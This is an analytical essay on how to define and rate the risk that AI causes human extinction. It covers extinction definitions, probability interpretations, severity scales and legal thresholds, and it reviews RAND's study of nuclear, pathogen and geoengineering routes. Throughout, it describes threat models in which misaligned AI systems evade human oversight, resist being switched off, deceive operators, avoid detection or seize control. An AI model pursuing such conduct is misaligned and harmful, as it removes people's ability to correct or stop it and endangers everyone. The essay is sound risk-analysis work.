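# Rating the Risk That AI Eliminates Humanity: Severity Scales, Likelihood Estimates and the Difficulty of Combining Them

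## What is being rated: human extinction caused by AI out of control

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) brings about the death of every living human. The worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all wrote about machines that might escape their makers' control. Researchers and company heads now put percentages on the risk, and critics answer that nobody can justify a number for an event without precedent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that loss of control is one of four systemic risks that must be assessed under the code of practice accompanying the European Union's AI Act. Many of these people have different events in mind, though, so a rating means little until the rater has said what would count as the event happening.

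### The scenario

A company or a government builds AI systems that can plan, use tools and act for long stretches without a person approving each step. The systems pursue a goal that their makers did not intend. Whether or not people notice in time, they cannot correct the systems or switch them off, and the systems' actions leave no human alive.

Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. This can happen by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The goal it had learned matched the intended one only during training.

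The step from a harmless case like the misplaced coin to extinction rests on the argument that, whatever a system's final goal, it will usually get further with more resources and without anyone switching it off. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, retells the standard illustration, popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might, without hating people, kill them to prevent them from deactivating it, or use their bodies as raw material. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, gives a less fanciful version, in which a highly capable system gets around human oversight and alters the earth's environment on a large scale, indifferent to whether people survive.

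According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, control can fail in this way only if AI systems are capable of undermining it, tend to use that capability, and are deployed with the access to do so. Some sceptics argue that AI will never have the necessary capabilities. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Misuse and slow loss of influence

The risk rated here is human extinction caused by loss of control of AI, not by misuse. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives these as the two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts, and a single headline percentage often covers both. A terrorist who designs a pathogen with the help of an AI system is misusing it. The system does what its user wants, so the remedy is to stop the user.

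*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people could cause loss of control deliberately, by releasing highly autonomous systems. Such cases are hard to separate from misuse. This section counts the resulting deaths as misuse if the person who released the system wanted everyone dead, and as loss of control if that person only wanted a machine free of human orders. A rater could use a different rule, but needs to choose one.

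People can lose influence slowly if they hand one decision after another to AI systems that are cheaper or better at making them, until nobody can take the decisions back. Researchers call this passive loss of control, while in active loss of control the systems work around oversight. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues use the term gradual disempowerment, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises as several social systems each drifting away from human influence and interacting as they do. Kasirzadeh describes another slow route, in which smaller AI-driven harms weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Either process could conceivably end in extinction. But evidence that a society is growing dependent on AI differs from evidence that a machine resists shutdown, so a rating that combines the two risks is hard to check against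 either kind of evidence.

### Three endpoints

"Eliminating humanity" may mean any of three outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes them, then traces the pathways that might lead to each.

Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. If a disaster killed 99.99% of some eight billion people, about 800,000 would survive, and humanity would not be extinct. It would also not be extinct while a last generation, with no prospect of children, was still alive. This affects claims about extinction by a certain date, since a population that became sterile in 2090 could easily still be alive in 2100.

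In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation, and with it most of what humanity might have become. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, among whom advanced technology never re-emerges.

In permanent disempowerment, people lose any real influence over their future for good. This could happen without a collapse or any deaths, and people may be numerous and comfortable while it does. For example, parliaments in a prosperous world might still meet and vote, while the systems that run the economy no longer respond to their decisions.

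Extinction can also occur without the other two. For example, humans might die out while intelligent, sentient successors, perhaps created by humans, go on to build a flourishing civilisation.

The usual umbrella term is existential catastrophe, an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is one kind, assuming that no successor carries humanity's prospects forward, an assumption Sienicki and Sienicki make explicit. Global catastrophe is a looser term for a worldwide disaster that survivors may recover from. Its threshold varies. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the death of a tenth of the world's population.

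### Extinction or lost value

Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, asks whether existential catastrophe should mean extinction or the loss of something valuable. The extinction definition needs qualifying, though it looks simpler. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition has to specify *premature* extinction. It also can't depend on species boundaries, because our distant descendants could stop counting as *Homo sapiens* without anything terrible having happened. Greaves ends up with the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. This definition still leaves out the subsistence survivors and a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, though both seem comparably bad.

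Greaves therefore prefers a definition by lost value, with extinction as the yardstick. Since nobody can know at the time how the future will turn out, the value in question is expected value: the worth of each possible future multiplied by its probability, and the results added up. Write $E$ for the expected value of the future as things stand, $E_C$ for its expected value if event $C$ happens, and $E_X$ for its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. Then $C$ is an existential catastrophe when

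$$E - E_C > \alpha\,(E - E_X),$$

where $\alpha$ is some large fraction. Greaves allows 90% and thinks 50% reasonable too, and adds that the loss should be permanent.

An example with invented numbers shows the advantage of using expected value. Suppose the future is worth 100 in expectation, immediate extinction is worth 0, and $\alpha$ is 90%. A dictatorship then seizes the world, with a 1% chance that people ever overthrow it. The future is worth 2 if the dictatorship lasts and 100 if it is overthrown, so the expected value is now 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or 2.98. The takeover counts as an existential catastrophe because the drop of about 97 exceeds 90. A definition based on the best future still possible would not count it, because that future is still worth 100.

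Greaves judges an event by what it would bring about, rather than by what people could infer from hearing of it. If a dictatorship secretly makes itself permanent and people later find out, the discovery is dreadful news but makes nothing worse, so Greaves wants to count only the takeover.

The value definition makes the rating depend on ethical views. People who think the goodness of the world is the sum of all the welfare in it will find early extinction enormously bad. The implications are less clear for those who care only about how events affect particular people, and some philosophers have argued that extinction would be a net gain because of the harm humans do to other animals. Two raters could therefore agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it contained an existential catastrophe. They would have no such dispute about whether any humans were alive, which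 is a good reason to estimate the likelihood of extinction without judging its value, and to leave that argument for the question of severity.

### Risk and the two readings of probability

Kasirzadeh finds four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of one, the probability of one, and that probability multiplied by the consequences. The Society for Risk Analysis defines it as uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity. Here, a risk means a likelihood together with a severity. A rating must give both, and how to combine them is a separate problem.

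Likelihood is harder to define, because philosophers disagree about what a probability is. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) lists five interpretations, two of which matter most here.

On the frequency interpretation, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run. If 30 in every 10,000 houses of some type burn down each year, an insurer can put the yearly chance that such a house burns down at 0.3%. This method requires a record of many similar cases and a decision about which cases count as similar. Hájek (2006), in *Probability*, identifies single events and the choice of comparison class as problems for frequency accounts.

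Human extinction caused by AI is hard to rate from the historical record because it has never happened and can happen only once. The record would also show zero human extinctions whatever the odds were, because anyone who consults it is alive. Imagine a hundred separate worlds that each build advanced AI and each face a 10% chance of dying from it. About ninety survive, and historians on all of them find no extinction in their records, just as they would if the chance had been one in a million. Greaves makes a related point about definitions, which is that extinction cannot be defined by the change it makes to an observer's beliefs, because "the evaluator herself is annihilated".

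The remaining interpretation treats probability as a degree of belief, a measure of how confident someone is, and it applies to single events without difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the classic betting test. If £10 is the price at which you would willingly either buy or sell a ticket that pays £100 if some event occurs, your probability for that event is 10%. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will end, so the usual fix is to ask what price you would think fair, whether or not you ever place the bet.

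Degrees of belief are personal, but they must be consistent with one another. If someone gives extinction a 20% chance and existential catastrophe of every kind, including extinction, only 15%, they should be willing to pay £20 for a ticket that pays £100 if extinction occurs, and to sell for £15 a ticket that pays £100 if any existential catastrophe occurs. These two trades leave them £5 down. If extinction occurs, the payouts cancel, and if no catastrophe occurs, neither ticket pays, so in both cases they lose £5. If some other existential catastrophe occurs, they owe another £100. They lose money in every case, so the two figures are inconsistent. Figures that pass this test can still be badly wrong.

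Not everyone has a single figure. Someone who would pay at most £1 for the ticket but would not sell it for less than £30 has an opinion too vague for one number, and someone who refuses to name any price may have no probability to report. This is a respectable position that many people hold about AI.

Verbal ratings need the same care. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of AI behaviour, covering models available up to mid-2025, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They use the phrase to grade the strength and direction of the evidence, and they state explicitly that it is not an estimate of likelihood, although it sounds like a low probability.

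### What a usable statement has to specify

The best-known shorthand for these degrees of belief is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may cover extinction, disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for calculating the probability. This looseness can make estimates look comparable when they may not be. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" when an interviewer asked for his p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed that figure alongside the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% for human extinction, although nothing in Amodei's words shows that the two estimates concern the same event.

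To be usable, a statement has to specify the outcome, the cause, the period, and whether the figure is conditional on someone building advanced AI. Amodei's remark doesn't clearly specify any of them.

| Element | Amodei's remark | A version that meets the list |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Things go "really, really badly" | Every living human dies |
| Cause | The future of AI in general | AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop |
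| Period | None | Before 2100 |
| Condition | None | Someone builds AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work before 2100 |

The full claim is "If someone builds AI before 2100 that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, there is an X% chance that AI systems beyond human control will kill every living human before 2100." The probability is X because Amodei gave his 25% estimate in answer to a vaguer question, and nobody can apply it to this one without asking him again.

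The same beliefs could produce very different figures, depending on what is being rated. Suppose, for illustration, that a speaker gives a 25% chance of a very bad AI outcome before 2100, and that extinction through loss of control accounts for a fifth of that. The chance of such extinction is then 5%. If the speaker also gives an 80% chance that someone builds advanced AI before 2100, and weaker AI could not cause extinction, then the chance of extinction given that advanced AI is built is 5% divided by 0.8, or 6.25%.

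The period an estimate covers can matter even more. A risk of 10% per decade would come to about 65% over a century, since the chance of surviving ten such decades is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. In the public dispute of September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, came closer to a usable claim when he put the chance of AI killing everyone "within the next decade" at over 10% (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

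After stating the outcome, the rater ranks its severity, tests whether it could happen at all, and estimates its likelihood. The rater then checks what the estimate is based on, combines likelihood with severity, and either makes a decision or reports to whoever has to make one.

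## Ranking severity: where extinction sits on the scales

Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened. Some disaster scales also account for its probability, including the Torino scale for asteroid impacts and the colour scale that Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger designed for global catastrophes. Human extinction comes at or near the top of scales that measure only severity, but on some of them it shares the top level with disasters that kill a few thousand people.

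### Bostrom's grid

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly the event would affect each person in that group, and it can be endurable or terminal. People can recover from or cope with an endurable event, even a very destructive one, whereas a terminal event kills or permanently cripples them. An existential risk is one that is both global and terminal.

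According to Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković added a wider scope to the grid in 2008: "transgenerational", which covers every generation that could ever exist as well as the people now alive. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, then divided scope into five levels: personal, local, global, trans-generational (now meaning many generations) and pan-generational (all or nearly all future generations). He also renamed intensity "severity", with three levels: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. A crushing event causes death or a drastic and permanent loss of quality of life.

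The table classifies five events under both versions. The 2002 column gives Bostrom's own placements, and the 2013 column applies the later definitions.

| Event | 2002 grid | 2013 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals your car | Personal, endurable | Personal, endurable |
| You die in a car crash | Personal, terminal | Personal, crushing |
| Genocide | Local, terminal | Local, crushing |
| The ozone layer thins | Global, endurable | Global, endurable |
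| Humanity goes extinct | Global, terminal | Pan-generational, crushing |

The grid orders some pairs of events but not others. A genocide is worse than a fatal car crash, because it is equally deadly for each victim and has far more victims. The grid can't rank a fatal crash against a recession, because the recession affects more people but the crash does more harm to its victim, and the grid has no rule for weighing the number of people affected against the harm to each. This problem doesn't arise for extinction, which has the highest level on both axes.

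The revision matters most for disasters just short of extinction. Suppose a plague kills 99% of people and the rest rebuild. Because humankind recovers, the plague seems to count as global and endurable on the 2002 grid, in the same box as the thinning of the ozone layer. The 2002 definitions also allow intensity to describe each victim instead of humankind, which would make the plague terminal. In *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of research on existential risk, the chapter *Endgame Philosophy* objects that Bostrom's typology puts violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category. The objection seems fair to the 2002 grid. Under the 2013 definitions, the plague is global and crushing, and it differs from extinction only in scope, meaning its effect on later generations.

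The scope axis also has a flaw, because it measures both how many people an event affects and how long the effects last. A hereditary disease in one family can last for centuries without ever being global, so it has no obvious place on the axis. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, proposed replacing the typology altogether. These problems don't affect the rating of extinction, which is as wide and as lasting as an event can be, but they do affect the rating of permanent disempowerment. If people live comfortably forever under machines they cannot overrule, the event is pan-generational, but raters will disagree about whether losing self-government reduces quality of life drastically enough to be crushing.

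### Cascio's classes

The futurist Jamais Cascio proposed a more physical scale at the end of 2006. In an account published by Boing Boing (2007), he said he was tired of loose talk about the end of the world and wanted an "Apocalypse Richter Scale" so that people could agree on how bad a given apocalypse would be. Its classes run from 0 to 5, followed by an X.

| Class | Name | What is left |
|---|---|---|
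| 0 | Regional catastrophe | Global civilisation, with whole regions in ruins |
| 1 | Human die-back | Humanity, with civilisation in ruins |
| 2 | Civilisation extinction | Scattered survivors with little hope of recovery |
| 3 | Human extinction | Other species, but no people |
| 4 | Biosphere extinction | Little life of any kind |
| 5 | Planetary extinction | A sterile planet |
| X | Planetary elimination | No planet |

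Class 3 has two subclasses, one for engineered causes and one for natural ones. Even class 0 covers a local nuclear war or a minor asteroid impact. *Eschatological taxonomy* (2007), a blog copy of the table, puts class 0 deaths at between millions and hundreds of millions and rates humankind's chance of recovery as "excellent".

The Lifeboat Foundation's *Classifying Extinction Risks* lists Cascio's classes as an alternative to Bostrom's classification of existential risks, which it considers among the most complete but hard to get people to accept. Bostrom's classification relies on the idea of posthumanity, meaning successors who have used technology to go far beyond present human abilities, and the Foundation thinks this alienates anyone not already interested in the idea. Cascio's classes don't require a view about posthumans, because a rater only has to ask who and what is still alive.

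Extinction through AI has no fixed class. In Cascio's example for class X, "post-Singularity beings" vastly more intelligent than present-day humans take the planet apart to make computronium, which is matter arranged for computing. The paperclip machine would also belong in class X if it used the whole earth as raw material. An AI system that made the environment uninhabitable might belong in class 4, and one that released a disease specific to humans would belong in class 3. Humans die out in all these cases, so a rating of human extinction can treat classes 3 to X as a tie, although the classes above 3 matter to someone who cares about other species. Permanent disempowerment without deaths has no class, because Cascio ranks physical destruction and disempowerment might not cause any.

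### Official and legal thresholds

Other definitions use numbers. The figure of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites for global catastrophe, comes from the introduction to Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The editors offered it as a clear case of a global catastrophe, though people often quote it as a threshold. They gave 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage as an example of a disaster too small to qualify. They deliberately left the border between the two vague, so their definition doesn't settle whether a disaster that kills a million people counts.

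The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) scores the impact of national emergencies from 1 to 5 and gives example bands for deaths: 1 to 8 at level 1, 9 to 40 at level 2, 41 to 200 at level 3, 201 to 1,000 at level 4, and more than 1,000 at level 5, which officials call catastrophic. More than 2,000 casualties, or a cost in the tens of billions of pounds, also indicates level 5. Deaths are only part of the score, which covers seven kinds of impact, including disruption to essential services and environmental harm. Officials count mainly the effects on the UK.

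The current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and probably uses the same bands as the 2025 edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" rating in the new edition means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds, as in 2025.

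American state laws on AI set much lower thresholds. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Fifty-one serious injuries and no deaths would meet the casualty threshold, so summaries that give it as "50 deaths" are wrong. An earlier draft set the number at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

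New York reached the same definition by a similar route. The original bill used the term "critical harm" and a threshold of 100 or more people killed or seriously injured. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's term, 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds, and list of incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

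| Source | Label | Smallest qualifying harm to people | Smallest qualifying cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Global catastrophe | 10 million deaths is a clear case | $10 trillion is a clear case |
| UK register (2025 bands) | Level 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 deaths, or more than 2,000 casualties | Tens of billions of pounds |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |

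"Catastrophic" therefore covers everything from 51 injured people to human extinction. When a company says it has assessed its models for catastrophic risk under SB 53, a reader can't tell from the phrase whether it considered extinction. The single-incident requirement also excludes most versions of gradual disempowerment, in which no one event causes the damage.

### The open-ended top band

All these definitions set a minimum but no maximum. The effect is easiest to see in the British register, because the maximum for each lower level is five times that of the level below. If that pattern continued, level 5 would stop at 5,000 deaths, the death of everyone in the UK (about 69 million people) would be level 11, and the death of all eight billion people in the world would be level 14. Because the actual scale stops at 5, its top level covers what would otherwise be ten levels, and an accident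 that kills 1,500 people gets the same score for deaths as human extinction.

The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) places both a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill and a failure of the drinking water supply at level 5, although their death tolls could easily differ a hundredfold. Officials have just raised the water supply failure to that level after finding that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought.

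This design suits the register's purpose. Officials use it to plan hospital beds, stockpiles and emergency crews. Beyond some level of severity they would send everything available, and they don't need to plan for the aftermath of extinction. For each risk they also describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes highly unlikely extremes, so they might exclude an AI accident that killed everyone before scoring it. And they treat the evolving impact of AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that they assess by a separate method without the five levels. The low thresholds in the state laws also make sense, because they determine which risks developers have to assess and disclose. A law that applied only to risks of extinction would miss nearly every warning sign.

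A scale like this works poorly for comparing AI extinction with other dangers. A company that rates its worst AI scenario 5 out of 5 has told its board only that the scenario is at least as bad as a large industrial disaster. The simplest remedy is to add one level for human extinction alone and another below it for disasters that kill a large share of humanity but leave survivors who can recover. The rater then has to decide how far apart those two levels are.

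### How much worse than near-extinction?

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everybody can agree that each outcome is worse than the one before it. Parfit asked whether the bigger difference is between peace and 99% or between 99% and 100%. He expected most people to choose the first, but thought the second was much bigger.

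Counting deaths supports the majority view. With eight billion people alive, a war that kills 99% causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the remaining 1% adds 80 million. By this measure, the step from peace to 99% is 99 times as large as the step from 99% to 100%.

Parfit's case depends on what those 80 million people could go on to do. The earth may stay habitable for another billion years or so, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Nearly all of human history may therefore still be to come if the survivors recover, and all of that would be lost if they died. Parfit thought that people with quite different values could accept this argument. Those who want as much happiness as possible will regret the happy lives that never take place, while those who care more about science, art or moral progress will regret that these stop so early. Bostrom concluded in a 2013 paper that,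 on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. The size of that value depends on the number of future lives, which has to be calculated separately.

Parfit's argument holds only if the survivors would recover and the future would be good on balance. A remnant that lived at subsistence level forever, like the one Greaves describes, would lose almost as much of the future as extinction would. When AI is the cause, the argument also depends on the machines not carrying on whatever was valuable. If they turned out to be sentient and to lead good lives, someone who accepts the argument would have to treat the outcome as less bad, while still counting the eight billion deaths in full.

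The person-affecting reply to this argument is that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for some particular person. The war that kills everyone is terrible for eight billion people, but the generations who would have followed never exist, so nobody misses out. The philosopher Jan Narveson put the idea this way in 1973: morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On this view, the step from 99% to 100% adds the deaths of 80 million people, which is horrifying but much smaller than the 7.92 billion deaths in the first 99%.

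Parfit objected to such views with what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Suppose a government's policy of using up natural resources makes life comfortable now but hard in 200 years. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive in 200 years would not have existed without it. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off. On a strict person-affecting view, there is then nothing wrong with what the policy did to them, but most people think something was wrong. Counting possible people also causes problems. If every additional happy life makes the world better, then a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. He never found a theory that avoided it to general satisfaction, and philosophers still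 have not settled the matter.

The choice between these views can change the order of outcomes as well as the distances between them. For example, raters might compare extinction with a war that kills 99% of people but is followed by full recovery, and with permanent disempowerment in which people live comfortably and no one is killed. A person-affecting rater will probably rate disempowerment least severe, the war far worse and extinction a little worse than the war. A rater who counts future generations may rate the war least severe, because humanity's long-term future is preserved, and may put disempowerment close to extinction if most of the future's value depends on human control. Both raters consider extinction the worst outcome, but they would spend money on preventing quite different things.

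### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, tested Parfit's claim about how most people judge extinction. They questioned 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and UK students across several experiments. Participants thought humanity needs to prevent its own extinction, but most did not see extinction as uniquely bad.

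In the central experiment, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They then judged which was the greater worsening, from no catastrophe to 80% dying or from 80% dying to everyone dying. Only about 23% chose the second, which the researchers counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

Other participants saw altered versions of the question. When the victims were zebras, about 44% found extinction uniquely bad. When the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, about 47% did. Prompting people to think about the long-term consequences also raised the share. It was highest, at about 77%, in the version where survival would lead to a utopian future.

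Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on immediate death and suffering and give little thought to what comes after. The sterility version supports this quite well, since it removes the deaths but keeps the loss of future generations, and roughly doubles the share of participants who choose extinction. Replacing Parfit's 99% death toll with 80% also made extinction easier to choose, because the step to 100% then adds 1.6 billion deaths instead of 80 million. Most participants still chose the step from 0% to 80%.

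The utopia result counts against the claim that the public holds the person-affecting view. Someone who gives no weight to people who may never exist should answer the same way however wonderful those people's lives would be. Many participants chose extinction when the lost future was utopian, which suggests that most do give such people some weight once they have them in mind. But participants may simply have inferred from the glowing description of the future which answer the researchers wanted.

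Warren, who edits the British Psychological Society's research digest, goes further than the data when he reads the findings as evidence of cognitive biases that more careful reflection might overcome. An answer that changes with the wording shows that people have not thought the matter through, but only someone who already believes Parfit was right can call the 23% figure the product of a bias. A philosopher who holds the person-affecting view would say that the utopia version produced the error.

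### What a severity rank can tell a decision-maker

Ranking outcomes is enough for some purposes, such as separating recoverable disasters from unrecoverable ones, which Bostrom's grid and Cascio's classes do best. But the levels form an ordinal scale, so the distance between them means nothing by itself, and ordinary arithmetic on them goes wrong. Suppose an accident is equally likely to kill 4 people, which is level 1 on the British scale for deaths, or 5,000, which is level 5. The average level is 3, which suggests between 41 and 200 deaths, but the average number of deaths is 2,502.

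A severity rating for AI extinction is more useful when accompanied by a plain description of the outcome: everyone dies and no later generation is born. Readers can then judge the severity whether or not they count future generations. Severity alone cannot determine whether AI deserves more attention than another threat to the whole species. An asteroid that killed everyone would occupy the same box of Bostrom's grid as an AI system that did so, so ranking one threat above the other depends on their likelihoods.

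## Testing whether AI could kill everyone

Most accounts of an AI disaster explain how a great many people might die, but an account of extinction also has to explain how the last survivors would die, and they would be the hardest to kill. With about eight billion people alive, it would take ten disasters in a row, each killing nine in ten of those left, to bring the number below one. Each disaster would probably be harder to cause than the one before, because the survivors would be on remote islands, in polar stations or at sea, and by then they would be on their guard.

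A disaster could eliminate humanity without killing everyone directly, because a group that is too small will die out. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Reducing eight billion people to a few thousand would still take about six rounds, each killing 90% of those left. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics carried by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, which is one round. Millions of the survivors' descendants are alive today.

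Extinction requires a catastrophe that reaches nearly everyone, in every kind of environment where people live, and leaves any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. It must also unfold too quickly for people to understand what is happening and respond.

### RAND's search for a scenario

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study that Vermeer led with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would not prove it, since somebody else might find one later. The team counted only the death of everyone as extinction, and asked whether an AI system could cause it, not whether it would try.

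The RAND team examined three possible means of extinction, beginning with nuclear war. AI might contribute to a nuclear war if a government gave it a role in nuclear decisions, if it deceived the people who hold launch authority, or if it gained control of weapons without permission. The nine nuclear states have just over 12,000 warheads. The team estimated that even the worst use of them would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few to irradiate all the world's farmland. The result would be cataclysmic in all three cases, but some people would probably survive. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's report as finding "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by this means.

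The researchers found engineered disease harder to dismiss. They thought it could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that AI could help it spread quickly around the world. But communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so the AI system would have to find and kill them some other way. By then the people who run power stations and data centres would be dead or in hiding, and the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. The researchers could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but they could not rule it out.

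The third means was malicious geoengineering, or heating the planet on purpose. Speeding up ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It was only a potential falsification because they could not see clearly what AI would contribute. Someone would have to produce the gases on an enormous scale and hide both the production and its effects from international monitoring, and a human government might attempt the same thing.

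Across all three scenarios, the team concluded that an AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

An attempt would fail if any of these were missing. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to, and describes extinction as very hard to achieve but "not absurd". Vermeer still opposes halting AI development because that would give up benefits people care about to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent gases, improving pandemic surveillance and doing more research on AI safety, all of which would help whatever the source of the danger.

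The team acknowledged that testing each means separately could understate the danger. A hostile actor could combine them, and a collapsed society would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Suppose three different catastrophes would each leave 1% of people alive. If surviving one did not affect a person's chance of surviving the others, all three together would leave 8,000 people out of eight billion, close to the minimum for recovery. The number would probably be much higher, because the same remote and well-supplied communities would tend to survive all three. It would be lower if the first catastrophe destroyed what people needed to survive the second.

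The first item on RAND's list, an objective of causing extinction, conflicts with the usual argument about AI, in which a machine kills everyone in pursuit of another goal, such as making paperclips. Sienicki and Sienicki also hold that an AI catastrophe requires neither hostility nor intent to harm. Part of the disagreement comes from the means RAND chose to study. Its geoengineering scenario couldn't happen by accident, because it requires years of concealment. But a system that covered the earth with power plants and computers for its own purposes could make it uninhabitable as a side effect. RAND did not examine that case, so its finding that extinction requires intent applies only to the three means it studied.

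### Means that nobody has thought of

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI system would limit itself to three means. The Observatory thinks RAND's method was poor because the researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves.

People who make this argument often compare it to chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. The comparison is helpful, but skill has limits in chess too, since no player can checkmate a lone king with only a king and a bishop. RAND's team in effect argued that skill is also not enough to kill eight billion scattered people, at least with the methods they examined. The Observatory thinks there are other methods.

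Nobody can test that claim, because there is no way to show that a list of means is complete. The Observatory concedes that calculation would do little to prove or disprove its own scenario, and calls the subject "inherently frustrating" for this reason. One reader answered that even a superhuman system would have only a limited set of tools, and that the natural first step would be to name a strategy RAND had missed. That seems a reasonable request. RAND's results cover only known means, and an unknown one could still exist, but that possibility alone gives a rater no reason to choose one probability over another.

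The Observatory also argues that an AI system might take control first, which is much easier than killing everyone, and then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. People who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered.

This objection is stronger because it removes two of the obstacles RAND relied on. A system already in control would not need secrecy and could take centuries to deal with isolated survivors. It would still have to run its own power supply and factories before it could do without people, and it would need a reason to continue. The occupiers of the Netherlands murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, which supports the view that control makes killing easier, but most of the population survived, partly because the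 occupiers wanted a working country. The Observatory claims that extinction could follow "if desired", so a separate argument has to show why the system would desire it or would not care.

### Getting from a computer to the physical world

RAND's team thought an extremely lethal engineered disease was probably achievable. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, is much more doubtful. In a 2026 CNN story carried by Scripps News, Xing compares making one to building a Lego model without instructions. The parts have to come together in the right order and under the right conditions, and one mistake ruins it. Xing argues that if a good design were enough, developing new drugs would be easy, and points out that designs for chemical weapons are freely available online, yet such weapons are rare because laws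 and policing control the supply of what is needed to make them.

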